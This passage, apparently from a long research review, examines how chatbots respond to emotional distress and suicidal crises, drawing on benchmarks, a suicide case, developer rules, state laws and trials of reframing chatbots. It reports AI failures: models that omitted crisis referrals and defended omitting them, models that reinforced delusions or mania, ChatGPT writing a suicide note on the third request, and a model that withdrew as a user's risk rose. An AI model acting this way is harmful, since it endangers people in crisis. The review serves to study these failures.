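Suppose the student instead writes, "I'm obviously not cut out for this. I don't see the point of being here anymore." They might mean being in the program or being alive. A chatbot that replies "One draft doesn't prove anything" is responding to the first meaning without knowing whether the student intended it.

### Why a reframe has to wait

Reappraisal changes how a person sees a situation but not the situation, which can be fine after a bad meeting. But someone who may be about to attempt suicide needs to be safe before they work on feeling better, and that usually takes another person who can stay with them or help them get care. Gross calls this kind of change to a person's circumstances "situation modification", and a chatbot can do very little of it alone.

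In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a nonprofit for people with suicidal thoughts, says she would first ask what those thoughts have been like today, when the first one came, and what happened right before it, because the answers show what triggers them. Reframing may still help later, when a therapist might question the person's harsh view of themselves, but a listener who starts there doesn't find out how much danger the person is in.

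A person with psychosis may need medical treatment. Delusions are false appraisals, but arguing about the evidence can't replace that treatment. In mania, the emotion may be pleasant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, gives the example of a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow. A chatbot that looks only for distress would miss the problem and help the user find a flight.

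Reframing could also help keep someone in an abusive situation, so the chatbot should ask whether they are safe right now and who could help them.

### How chatbots respond in a crisis

Nix (2026) reported in the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. The article draws on *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI.

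Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a language model drafted criteria for a good reply, and the clinicians rewrote most of them and gave the most important ones more weight. Three other models then checked replies from 25 models against the criteria. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. The table shows the best score any model reached on each kind of criterion.

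| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the person to specific help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The disclaimer score matters less than it seems to, because the drafting model put a disclaimer criterion in every list it wrote and clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply met it. The low de-escalation score is more serious, because it means many replies were kind and harmless but did little to calm the crisis.

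In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one of the steps clinicians wanted for getting the person to help. That supports TIME's "frequently fail", but a model that misses a step may still offer help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with missed steps and found some route to human help in 94.5%, though 18% had none in the final reply. If that sample is representative, models offered no route in only about 2% of the crises they fully recognized (0.353 × 0.055). So chatbots usually refer people to help, but often in a generic or incomplete way.

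Models also scored hardly any better when the user was already acting on self-harm (71.9%) than when the user was planning it (70.0%). The gaps don't seem to come mainly from inability. Rein and colleagues showed models a reply that met a criterion next to one that missed it. Once the models knew the criterion, they could usually tell which reply met it, but they didn't think that reply was better. In about 39% of their explanations for missing referrals, the models argued that leaving the referral out was right.

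Some of those arguments may be reasonable, since a person doesn't always need a long list of services. The scoring favors longer replies and is based on US crisis services. No one in a real crisis read any of the replies.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, found clear progress in an evaluation it published in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models released since May 2024. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o.

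Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and occasionally with farewell notes. If the student asks for help with a goodbye message to the research group, they may just be leaving the program, but if they have already said "I don't see the point of being here anymore", the chatbot should find out what the message is for before writing it. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to read ambiguous requests in light of earlier signs of distress.

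Companion chatbots, which play a particular person or character, seem to respond to distress worse than general chatbots. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study in which general chatbots gave simulated teenagers no suitable referral in about 25% of conversations. Companion chatbots did so more often, and were also less empathetic and less likely to recognize when a teenager needed a professional.

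### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which she had set up to act as a therapist called Harry. According to NPR, her parents, her best friend and her human therapist didn't know that she was suicidal. Her mother, Laura Reiley, learned about the conversations months after Rottenberg died and shared the log of nearly 1,800 pages.

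When Rottenberg disclosed her suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT called her brave and gave her a six-step plan. It told her to seek professional help, make a safety plan and call 988, the US crisis line. The reply would probably earn credit on a benchmark for its referrals, but it's unclear whether she contacted the crisis line. Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore because so much of it came as bullet points.

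Whiteside read the log and concluded that the chatbot had responded to Rottenberg's requests more than to her state of mind. It didn't explore why she wouldn't tell her therapist, help her find a way to do so, or recognize her shame. Reiley now believes that Rottenberg, her daughter, who had always been successful, saw falling apart as evidence of failure. ChatGPT refused twice to write a suicide note, but wrote one the third time Rottenberg asked.

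A therapist who had heard what Rottenberg told ChatGPT could have assessed how much danger she was in and brought in other people, but ChatGPT had no way to contact anyone. Reiley, her mother, suspects that it also kept her from confiding in people who could have acted. Nobody can know whether it did, and without ChatGPT Rottenberg might have told no one at all. But the temporary relief Rimé describes could be enough to lead someone to put off a harder conversation with a parent.

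In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature called Trusted Contact. A user names someone, who has to agree to be the contact. If the user later talks about suicide or self-harm, ChatGPT warns that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves. A small team of trained people reviews the case, and if they see a serious concern, the contact gets a brief message that includes none of the chat. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, calls the feature a small step in the right direction. A user can switch to another account, and a friend who declines the invitation could add to the user's stress. She would prefer a trained human to join the conversation.

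### Does a scripted referral silence people?

If a chatbot answers a painful disclosure with only a phone number, the person may take the reply as a request to stop talking. If they do stop, the suppression experiments suggest that the feeling will stay as strong as before. However, nobody in those experiments received a referral, and a person who gets one might instead be relieved that help exists and call.

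The more serious danger is that people in distress stop telling anyone. There is little direct evidence of this, and it comes from patients talking about human care. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, reports that suicidal patients speak more honestly when clinicians don't judge or dismiss them, and that some describe empathetic encounters as life-affirming. It contrasts these with the experiences of some patients who were sent to an emergency department or hospitalized against their will. Those experiences are much more drastic than reading a hotline number on a screen, so they are weak evidence about chatbots.

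Some chatbots seem to pull back from people at risk. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* summarizes a study of one open model, OLMo-2-32b, which became less likely to invite further conversation as simulated users showed more signs of risk. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) criticizes several models for relying on formulaic replies. Both studies assessed what the chatbots wrote, not how people reacted to it.

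An experiment could settle much of this without withholding help from anyone. Every participant would get the same crisis line, and half would also get an acknowledgment, a question about their safety and an offer to keep talking. The researchers would record whether people continued the conversation and whether they contacted anyone in the following days. They would have to begin with people who are distressed but not in immediate danger.

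Until someone runs that experiment, a chatbot should give the referral and stay in the conversation. To the student it could write:

> Thank you for telling me. When you say you don't see the point of being here, do you mean in the program, or are you having thoughts of suicide?

If the student says it's suicide, the next reply should be short and should involve another person as soon as possible.

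> I can't call anyone for you, so I'd like to help you reach someone now. Are you in danger at this moment? If you're in the US, you can call or text 988. Who could be with you tonight? We can write to them together.

The offer to write the message is meant to address what Whiteside found missing from Rottenberg's log. These two replies, like the earlier ones to the student, are untested.

### What developers tell their models to do

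OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells models to acknowledge the user's feelings, suggest further support or crisis resources when appropriate, and "never change or quit the conversation". It gives three examples of wrong replies to a user who says they might kill themselves. One says the assistant isn't a therapist and moves straight to a hotline. Another offers a glib reframe, saying there are many great things to live for, and the third changes the subject.

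The reply it recommends is warmer. It offers sympathy, suggests that the user talk to someone they trust, and lists two crisis services, which is uncomfortably similar to what ChatGPT told Rottenberg. But it asks no questions, so it wouldn't reveal whether the user was in immediate danger.

The rules for delusions are more flexible. If a user calmly says that newscasters can read their thoughts, OpenAI recommends asking whether the newscasters ever failed to mention something the user was thinking. If the belief is causing the user stress, OpenAI considers that reply inadequate and recommends suggesting a clinician or a trusted person and giving a crisis line.

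On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced this version with one organized around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in practice overall.

OpenAI has also changed how it trains and tests its models. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's own standards. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark that includes milder problems, such as everyday stress and difficult relationships, which most earlier tests had neglected.

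Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and judgment than on rules, but it does set a minimum. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should point them to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business running the chatbot has told it otherwise. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should give that support and help them find other sources.

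### What the law requires

*What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026) describes two US state laws that require a crisis protocol. Under New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, operators of AI companions must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and must refer the user to a crisis service. California has had a similar requirement for companion chatbots since January 2026, and operators there must also publish their protocol. Illinois instead banned companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional, but people there can still tell a general chatbot about their depression.

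A company could comply with a referral requirement by showing a hotline number whenever a user mentions suicide. Most chatbots already provide referrals in a crisis, and the law would still leave developers to decide whether the chatbot also asks the user questions and tries to calm them.

### How the rules fit the process model

OpenAI's rules for a crisis agree fairly well with the process model. Under the rules, the chatbot should not shut the feeling down, and once distress is high, it should favor human help over argument. The process model similarly predicts that very intense emotion needs something else before a reframe.

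They suit ordinary distress less well. The 2025 Model Spec tells models to help the user feel heard and explore the experience "rather than focusing on 'fixing' the problem". In reply to the student's original message, a chatbot could follow that instruction by offering sympathy and suggesting a counselor. But sympathy alone left Nils and Rimé's viewers no less upset, and the student has a draft they can probably fix. The instruction is sensible for someone whose life is in danger, but a student with a week to revise would probably get more from a question about what the supervisor said.

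## Trials of chatbots and robots that reframe distress

If the process model is right, a chatbot or robot that gets people to describe one of their own problems and then helps them see it differently should lower their distress more than one that only listens. Researchers have built and tested several such systems on people, but few of the studies compare them with a system that only listens.

### Five sessions with a QTrobot

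In *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation*, Laban, Wang and Gunes (2025) put a QTrobot, a child-like humanoid robot 90 centimeters tall, in a university hall and a university department. Twenty-one students aged 18 to 27 each talked to it five times within two weeks, for about 17 minutes each time. The main questions were fixed in advance, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, an old model by then, wrote the robot's replies.

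Each session covered one part of life: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning or accomplishments. The order was always the same.

1. The robot asked about something good in that part of the student's life.
2. GPT-3.5 followed up on the answer.
3. After the student's next answer, GPT-3.5 named the feelings they had expressed and asked if they were ready for another question.
4. The robot went through these steps again with a second positive question.
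5. The robot asked about a difficulty in the same part of life.
6. GPT-3.5 reframed the difficulty and asked a question to encourage reflection.
7. GPT-3.5 followed up once more, and the robot said goodbye.

The instruction for the reframe began, "Help me to see the positive aspects of the negative experience I shared", and included a direction to use good things the student had mentioned earlier. This is a clever design because it gives the model true material to work with. If the student with the torn-apart draft had already described getting a difficult experiment to work, the robot could have contrasted that with "not cut out for this".

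The instruction also has a weakness, because it requires positive aspects whether or not there are any. One participant had seen keeping busy as bad because they did it out of loneliness and boredom, and was pleased when the robot called it good. This may well have comforted them, but they were presumably still lonely.

Average mood rose from 4.72 before a session to 5.35 after it, about two thirds of a standard deviation. The gains didn't build up, so students began each session in roughly the same mood. Over the study, their reported use of positive reappraisal rose by an estimated 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point between the first session and the fifth. They also reported more acceptance, more thinking about pleasant things, and more putting things into perspective.

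Rumination, self-blame, catastrophizing and blaming others did not change. Laban and colleagues find this reassuring, since the robot didn't encourage harmful habits. But self-blame is probably the habit the student with the draft most needs to lose. With only 21 people, a before-and-after comparison can reliably detect only fairly large changes, so the study may have missed a smaller effect on self-blame.

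The evidence that reappraisal rose is also weak. After a standard correction for testing the eight reported habits, only the change in putting things into perspective would remain statistically significant. The students also filled in the second questionnaire just after the robot had reframed a problem for them for the fifth time, when reappraisal was fresh in their minds.

### What a missing control group leaves open

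Laban and colleagues point out that each student served as their own control. This controls for stable differences between people, but not for changes that would have happened anyway, such as a deadline passing. It also can't separate the effect of the reframe from the effects of everything else in a session. The students also talked about themselves for a quarter of an hour, remembered good things, had something listen to them, and probably expected to feel better.

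Mood and positive reappraisal also rose among the caregivers who talked to Pepper, which offered no reframes. The two studies differ too much to compare the size of the changes, but the Pepper result makes it hard to attribute the students' improvement to the QTrobot's reframes.

A fairly cheap experiment could isolate the effect of the reframe. Half the students would have the same sessions, except that at step 6 the model would get the instruction from step 2, "Follow up on what I just shared with you".

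Within each session, the students' words and facial expressions became more negative, although their mood was better afterwards. (Laban and colleagues write in their conclusion that both became more positive, but their results show the opposite.) They suggest that negative feelings may need to peak before reappraisal brings relief. A simpler explanation is that the robot asked about good things first and difficulties last.

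The stress chatbot that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested on technology employees produced the reverse pattern. On three automatic measures, the employees' messages became less negative and less stressed as the conversation went on. That chatbot asked about the problem first and about opportunities last. In both studies, the tone of people's messages seems to have followed the order of the questions, so a developer who takes more cheerful messages as a sign of recovery could easily be measuring the effect of that order.

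The employees' own ratings are better evidence. They felt slightly less stressed about the situation and came to see stress itself as somewhat more useful. But they didn't rate the situation as significantly less demanding, or themselves as significantly more able to cope with it. Not everyone liked having to do all the reframing themselves. One employee wrote, "It might have been better if it had challenged me."

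### Terabot and Gross's strategies

Stefaniak, Gabor-Siatkowska and colleagues (2026) based the program in *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* directly on Gross's work. It is one of the few programs that deal with shame, the student's most likely emotion. The 35 participants were inpatients in Warsaw whose schizophrenia was in partial or complete remission.

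Terabot is a chatbot, not a robot. Patients had scripted spoken conversations with it in Polish for 20 to 30 minutes a day, over a planned five days, while a screen showed a looped film of a man in a hygiene mask. The exercises covered anger, anxiety and shame. In each one, Terabot asked the patient to recall a situation where they felt the emotion, explained how the emotion affects the body and behavior, and led a relaxation exercise. It then asked whether the feeling had eased and set homework.

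Stefaniak and colleagues match these steps to Gross's strategies, but some of the matches are loose. For example, they count linking an emotion to a remembered event as situation selection, although the patient isn't approaching or avoiding anything. What they call reappraisal is mostly general teaching, such as the reminder that people angry with a partner can forget how much they love them. Terabot's script doesn't offer a new interpretation of the event a patient describes. Its main help for the student's shame would be relaxation, which is response modulation.

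The researchers didn't use a scale to measure whether anger, anxiety or shame fell. Psychiatric symptoms didn't change significantly, but the researchers recorded them mainly to check that patients stayed stable. Patients found Terabot easy to understand (4.25 out of 5) and its exercises fairly helpful (3.69), but were neutral about whether it understood their emotions (3.00). These ratings suggest that stable patients will accept such a program with a human facilitator in the room, but they provide very little evidence about reappraisal.

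### A chatbot against a reappraisal exercise

Randomized trials can rule out some of these problems, depending on what the comparison group does. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of research on adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced stress by 0.41 standard deviations more than various control conditions did. That average comes from six studies and doesn't establish whether reframing was responsible.

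In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) tested the chatbot against a writing task, an unusually demanding comparison. They recruited 258 people with a specific problem in their romantic relationship and assigned 130 to Amanda and 128 to the writing task.

Amanda was GPT-4o, instructed to act as a relationship therapist. It was told to reflect what the person said, validate them, ask one question at a time, and give no advice for at least ten exchanges. Its instructions didn't mention reappraisal, but the writing task was a reappraisal exercise that earlier researchers had shown to help couples. People described a recent disagreement factually, then wrote about how a neutral outsider who wanted the best for everyone would see it. They also wrote about what might stop them from taking that view, and how they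 could succeed in taking it over the next two weeks.

Both groups improved on 13 of 14 outcomes. Over two weeks, distress about the problem fell by 0.72 points on a 7-point scale in the Amanda group and by 0.68 in the writing group. Vowels and colleagues had predicted that Amanda would do better, but it did so on only one pattern of communication, and that advantage was gone at follow-up.

This trial is closer to a comparison between a validating chatbot that eventually gives advice and reappraisal without a listener than to a test of a reframing chatbot. Interpreted this way, the result counts slightly against the process model, because the group explicitly told to reappraise did no better than the chatbot group. But Amanda's questions and suggestions may also have led people to see their problem differently. They rated the chatbot 3.64 out of 5 for new insights or perspectives, though they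 rated its support higher, at 4.46.

The lack of a difference also does not prove that the two are equally good. With about 120 people per group, a simple comparison at follow-up can reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.36 or more. The trial had no group that did neither task, so both groups might have improved with time alone. The analysis also left out people who stopped the conversation with Amanda, and they may have been the ones it helped least.

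### A chatbot for breakups

The strongest evidence for a machine that deliberately reframes distress comes from Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* They randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either one conversation of about 20 minutes with a chatbot called overit or surveys only.

The conversation had four phases. The chatbot asked what had happened, then looked for a belief that kept the distress going, such as "I'm not good enough". It then explored other explanations through "what if" questions, and finally asked what had changed in the person's thinking. In the third phase, it might ask the student, "What if the best researcher in your group had handed in the same draft?"

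Menzel and colleagues worried that a model instructed both to validate people and to challenge them would only validate them, so they called Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice at each turn. One call wrote the reply and was given only the instructions for the current phase. The other checked the last three exchanges for signs of progress, including whether the chatbot had identified and challenged a belief and whether the person had really considered an alternative. The chatbot couldn't move on to the "what if" questions until it had identified a belief to work on.

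The researchers measured distress about the breakup with a 16-item questionnaire.

| Time after the conversation | Fall with overit | Fall with surveys only | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.23 points | 3.68 points | 0.70 |
| About 36 days | 9.84 points | 7.26 points | 0.26 |

At 7 days, an overit user had about a 69% chance of having improved more than someone in the other group. By the later follow-up, this had dropped to about 57% because the other group was catching up, not because overit users had relapsed. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. A faster recovery would still be worth having, and it is more than the relief people get from talking, which in Rimé's account fades within hours.

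They based the design on *memory reconsolidation*, the theory that recalling an emotional memory makes it briefly changeable, so a person can store a revised version. If that happens, the benefit should last, whereas an ordinary reappraisal might wear off once someone stops applying it. The results fit either explanation, because a month is short and reappraisal can also have lasting effects.

To see whether a change in thinking explained the benefit, the researchers asked people whether they had experienced a sudden insight, or "aha moment". Overit users reported one more often, and people who reported one improved more. Statistically, insight accounted for about a third of overit's effect. This is the most direct attempt among these trials to measure reappraisal as the mechanism, but a yes-or-no question about insight is a crude measure. The researchers also couldn't assign insight at random,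 so people who were already getting better may have been more likely to have one.

The larger weakness is that the comparison group talked to nobody. Overit users got attention, a chance to tell their story and sympathetic replies as well as reframes. Only they saw their distress score presented as a "breakup recovery score". A third of participants didn't answer the 7-day survey, and the breakups had happened almost 18 months earlier on average. An effect of 0.70 is therefore probably too high an estimate of reframing's own effect.

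For comparison, Menzel and colleagues cite effects of 0.25 to 0.33 for Socrates 2.0, a tool in which several AI agents guide people through questions about their beliefs. In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2025) let 61 adults use the tool as much as they liked for four weeks and measured symptoms such as depression and social anxiety before and after.

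### From peers to a ten-minute exercise

Before language models could write decent reframes, Morris, Schueller and Picard built Panoply, a website where users practiced reappraisal with one another. They tested it in *Efficacy of a Web-Based, Crowdsourced Peer-To-Peer Cognitive Reappraisal Platform for Depression* (2015), randomly assigning 84 adults aged 18 to 35 to Panoply and 82 to online expressive writing. This is a better comparison than surveys alone because both groups could express themselves. They expected the site's social features to keep people coming back, since self-help programs often lose users.

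A much larger trial tested a ten-minute program derived from that approach. In *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*, Kaveladze, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) assigned 7,505 US adults with at least moderate depressive symptoms to one of 12 short programs or to a control lesson about trout. In the ten-minute program, called Interactive Cognitive Reappraisal, people read about the value of reframing and then reframed a negative thought of their own.

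Four weeks later, depression scores had fallen 0.76 points more in this group than in the trout group on a 27-point scale (d = 0.15). That was the largest effect of the 12 programs, but it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The trout group had improved by about 3 points over the same period, which is a good reason to distrust any study without a control group.

Two other programs dealt with negative thoughts. In one, a language model wrote a story about somebody overcoming the user's own negative thought, but this did not significantly reduce depression at four weeks. The other, an audio recording about challenging such thoughts, had the weakest effect on depression of all 12 programs. Kaveladze and colleagues suspect that the recording failed because it had no exercises. If so, people may need to do some of the reframing themselves, though the trial was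 too small to compare individual programs reliably.

### The trials side by side

| Study | People | Machine | Comparison | Outcome | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | 21 students | QTrobot with GPT-3.5 | None | Better mood after sessions, more positive reappraisal | After the fifth session |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | 100 employees | GPT-4o chatbot that asks for reframes | None | Stress down 0.29 points out of 5 | Right after the conversation |
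| Stefaniak and colleagues | 35 inpatients with schizophrenia | Terabot, a scripted speaking program | None | No significant change in symptoms | After the program |
| Held and colleagues | 61 adults | Socrates 2.0 | None | Small falls in symptoms | 1 month |
| Vowels and colleagues | 258 people with a relationship problem | Amanda, based on GPT-4o | Reappraisal in writing | Similar improvement in both groups | 2 weeks |
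| Menzel and colleagues | 254 adults after a breakup | overit, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Surveys only | Less distress than the comparison group | About 36 days |
| Kaveladze and colleagues | 7,505 adults with depressive symptoms | Ten-minute online programs, one on reappraisal | Lesson about trout | Slightly less depression with reappraisal, not significant after correction | 4 weeks |

### How far the trials test the five predictions

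The first prediction was that changing what an event means lowers distress more than expressing the feeling does. None of the trials in the table compares a chatbot that reframes with an equally attentive one that only listens and validates. Menzel and colleagues recommend this comparison as the next trial. Two experiments described earlier are similar to it, but Liu and colleagues' participants read replies about events they had only imagined, and Li and Shih's chatbot offered reappraisals to everyone.

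Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a specialized therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments only. This design would suit a study of reappraisal, but the specialized chatbot used solution-focused therapy, so the trial doesn't test reappraisal directly.

Nobody has tested the second prediction, that a reply that makes someone hide a feeling won't lessen it. Laban and colleagues take the students' more negative words and facial expressions as a sign that they were expressing their emotions rather than suppressing them. But the robot never discouraged anyone from showing a feeling, so the study had no comparison between the two.

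Overit helped people about equally regardless of how long ago their relationship had ended. This is only weak evidence against the third prediction, that an early reframe works better, because the prediction concerns the first hours after an upsetting event, before someone has settled on an interpretation, and most of these people had already had months to settle on one. A proper test would offer the same reframe at randomly chosen times, such as the evening of the event or three days later.

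Overit also seemed to help people more if they began with more distress, though that could be chance (p = 0.10). This doesn't refute the fourth prediction, that very intense emotion needs something else first, because the questionnaire measured distress about the breakup in general, not how upset people were when they opened the app. Other trials left out the people for whom the prediction matters most. Vowels and colleagues excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts or a violent partner, and Stefaniak and colleagues excluded patients in an acute psychotic crisis.

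The fifth prediction, that controllable problems call for action, has been tested only indirectly. One of the 12 programs in the large depression trial helped people plan positive activities, and after four weeks it worked about as well as the reappraisal program. But Kaveladze and colleagues didn't separate people who could change their situation from those who couldn't. On average, people who did any of the programs were very slightly less ready to make changes than the trout group (d = 0.05). That could mean a short program makes people a little complacent, or that some already felt better and saw less need to change.

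The stress chatbot's conversations suggest that people can reappraise a problem and also act on it. One employee, anxious about presenting to a large group of customers in a language that wasn't their own, had decided by the end of the conversation to use automatic captions and leave pauses for questions. Another, who was dealing with a team they said had no interest in a reasonable solution, complained that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable and cooperative. A student with a fixable draft is much like the first employee, while a student whose supervisor humiliates people every week is closer to the second.

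## What changes when the helper is an AI

In Nils and Rimé's experiment, viewers heard a more hopeful view of the film from a friend, partner or sibling, and a chatbot is none of these. Someone who accepts the process model could reply that this hardly matters because a reframe works by its content. If "Those are problems with the draft" is true and changes what the meeting means to the student, it should ease the shame whether a friend or a chatbot writes it. Comfort may be different, since part of its value could depend on who gives it.

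### Attention that costs nothing

A friend who gives up an evening to listen also shows the student that they care. The psychologist Anat Perry argues in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) that people use empathy to judge how close someone is to them and how committed that person will be in future. Empathy loses some of this function when it takes little effort or is automated. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), Perry reports experiments in which the effort people thought a human had made strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. A chatbot answers in seconds with almost no effort, so even a perfect reply is no evidence that anyone will support the student later.

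Several teams have tested this by putting different labels on similar replies. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. The two effects roughly canceled out. When the labels were accurate, participants felt equally heard by humans and AI, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

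Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote every reply, but people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written. They also thought less of a reply with that label if they suspected that AI had helped write it. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* adds that some participants would rather wait days or weeks for a human reply than get an AI reply immediately.

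The empathy penalty for an AI label is usually modest, but it also affects people with relevant training. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, the label made advice seem less empathic by d = 0.27. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which 84 graduate students in clinical psychology rated AI-written text higher for empathy until they knew its source.

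People have also rated AI replies higher when they knew the source. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people pick replies from two accurately labeled decks, "HUMAN" and "AI". In the first three studies, people picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies about 0.9 points higher on a 7-point scale when the human writers were undergraduate research assistants. The gap shrank to about 0.2 points when the human replies had been selected for quality and included some by crisis responders.

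Participants also thought the AI had put in more effort, which fits poorly with Perry's account. They may have been judging effort by how detailed a reply was rather than how hard it was for anyone to write. They also rated only replies from a source they had just chosen, mostly to situations they had imagined.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, researchers asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. The AI got clearly better ratings than the humans only among people who had wanted an AI. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic whichever partner people had wanted, so the difference probably came from how people received the replies.

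In nearly all of these comparisons, the human helpers are strangers. A chatbot that matches a stranger's five-minute effort may still be a poor substitute for a friend who comes over with dinner.

### Does the label change distress?

Rubin and colleagues found that the human label also brought more positive and fewer negative emotions, so the label can affect feelings as well as empathy ratings. Ratings alone wouldn't show this, because people could rate a reply as less empathic without feeling any worse.

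Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, found the opposite in a situation much like the student's. They had 600 employed US adults imagine arriving half an hour late for work at a university bookstore, then listen to a supervisor being rude to them about it. Each person wrote about how this felt and heard the same recorded message of support, which half believed came from a coworker and half from an AI.

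| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Coworker label | AI label | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of the helper's judgment | 3.45 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Negative affect | 3.06 | 2.80 | 0.28 |
| Anxiety | 3.73 | 3.19 | 0.57 |
| Stress | 3.39 | 2.97 | 0.37 |

The pattern held in a second study with 1,099 people, whether the supposed human was a coworker or a stranger at a support hotline. In both studies, less fear of judgment statistically accounted for part of the lower distress.

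The advantage mostly disappeared in a more realistic test. Raveendhran and Foulk asked 448 people to describe a bad encounter of their own and exchange one message with either a live person or GPT-3.5. People still feared the AI's judgment less (1.39 versus 1.74), but those who messaged it were no less distressed. Both groups had little fear to begin with, so the AI had little to relieve. The humans and the AI also wrote different replies, so differences in quality could have hidden an effect of whether the helper was a person or an AI.

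The effect of the label may depend on the kind of distress, which would reconcile these results with Rubin and colleagues'. Someone who has just been told off may see a coworker as a second critic, while someone who is lonely or grieving may mainly want another person to care. If so, an AI is fairly well suited to helping with the student's shame. But neither team tested this explanation, and Raveendhran and Foulk collected the data for their first two studies in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They also measured distress only immediately after the support, so their studies can't show whether the label affects recovery.

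### A listener with no feelings to protect

People may also fear human judgment more than they need to. Participants in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* expected a human to be more supportive than an AI (d = 0.43) but also more judgmental (d = 0.71). After talking with a human stranger for five minutes, they found people much less judgmental than they had expected (d = 1.02). The student can avoid this fear for an evening by talking to a chatbot, but a conversation with a labmate might show that the fear was exaggerated.

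An AI also can't get worn out. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, cite research suggesting that human supporters may withdraw from severe cases because of fatigue or to protect themselves. A helper's bad mood can also interfere with helping, as in *Put Your Oxygen Mask on First*. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, add that AI can express empathy without the biases that affect people. They judge these expressions by how they make people feel.

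This is mostly an advantage, but a friend's limits can be useful. A friend who has heard about the meeting four times will probably get bored and change the subject, but a chatbot has no such reason to change it. A friend who looks shocked to hear that the supervisor does this every week also gives the student evidence that such treatment isn't normal. A chatbot writing that it is shocked is much weaker evidence.

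### Hearing one side of the story

Friends often know things the student hasn't told them. A labmate may have sat through the meeting and seen the supervisor harshly criticize other people's drafts. A chatbot usually has only the student's account, which limits the reframes it can honestly offer.

| Reframe | A labmate | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "She does that to everyone's first draft." | May have seen it happen | Has to guess, or ask the student |
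| "You felt like this after your first talk, and the next one went well." | May remember both talks | Has only what the student has typed |
| "One draft can't show whether you can do research." | Can offer it honestly | Can offer it honestly |

The first two are reconstruals that depend on facts about the supervisor or the student's past. The third depends only on what follows from the event, so a chatbot is at no disadvantage for not having been at the meeting.

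A helper can easily slip from the third kind into guessing. Sidik describes a barista who fears for his job after his manager yells at him. A colleague might reassure him that the manager was probably just having a bad day. The colleague may have good grounds for saying so from working there, but a chatbot would be guessing.

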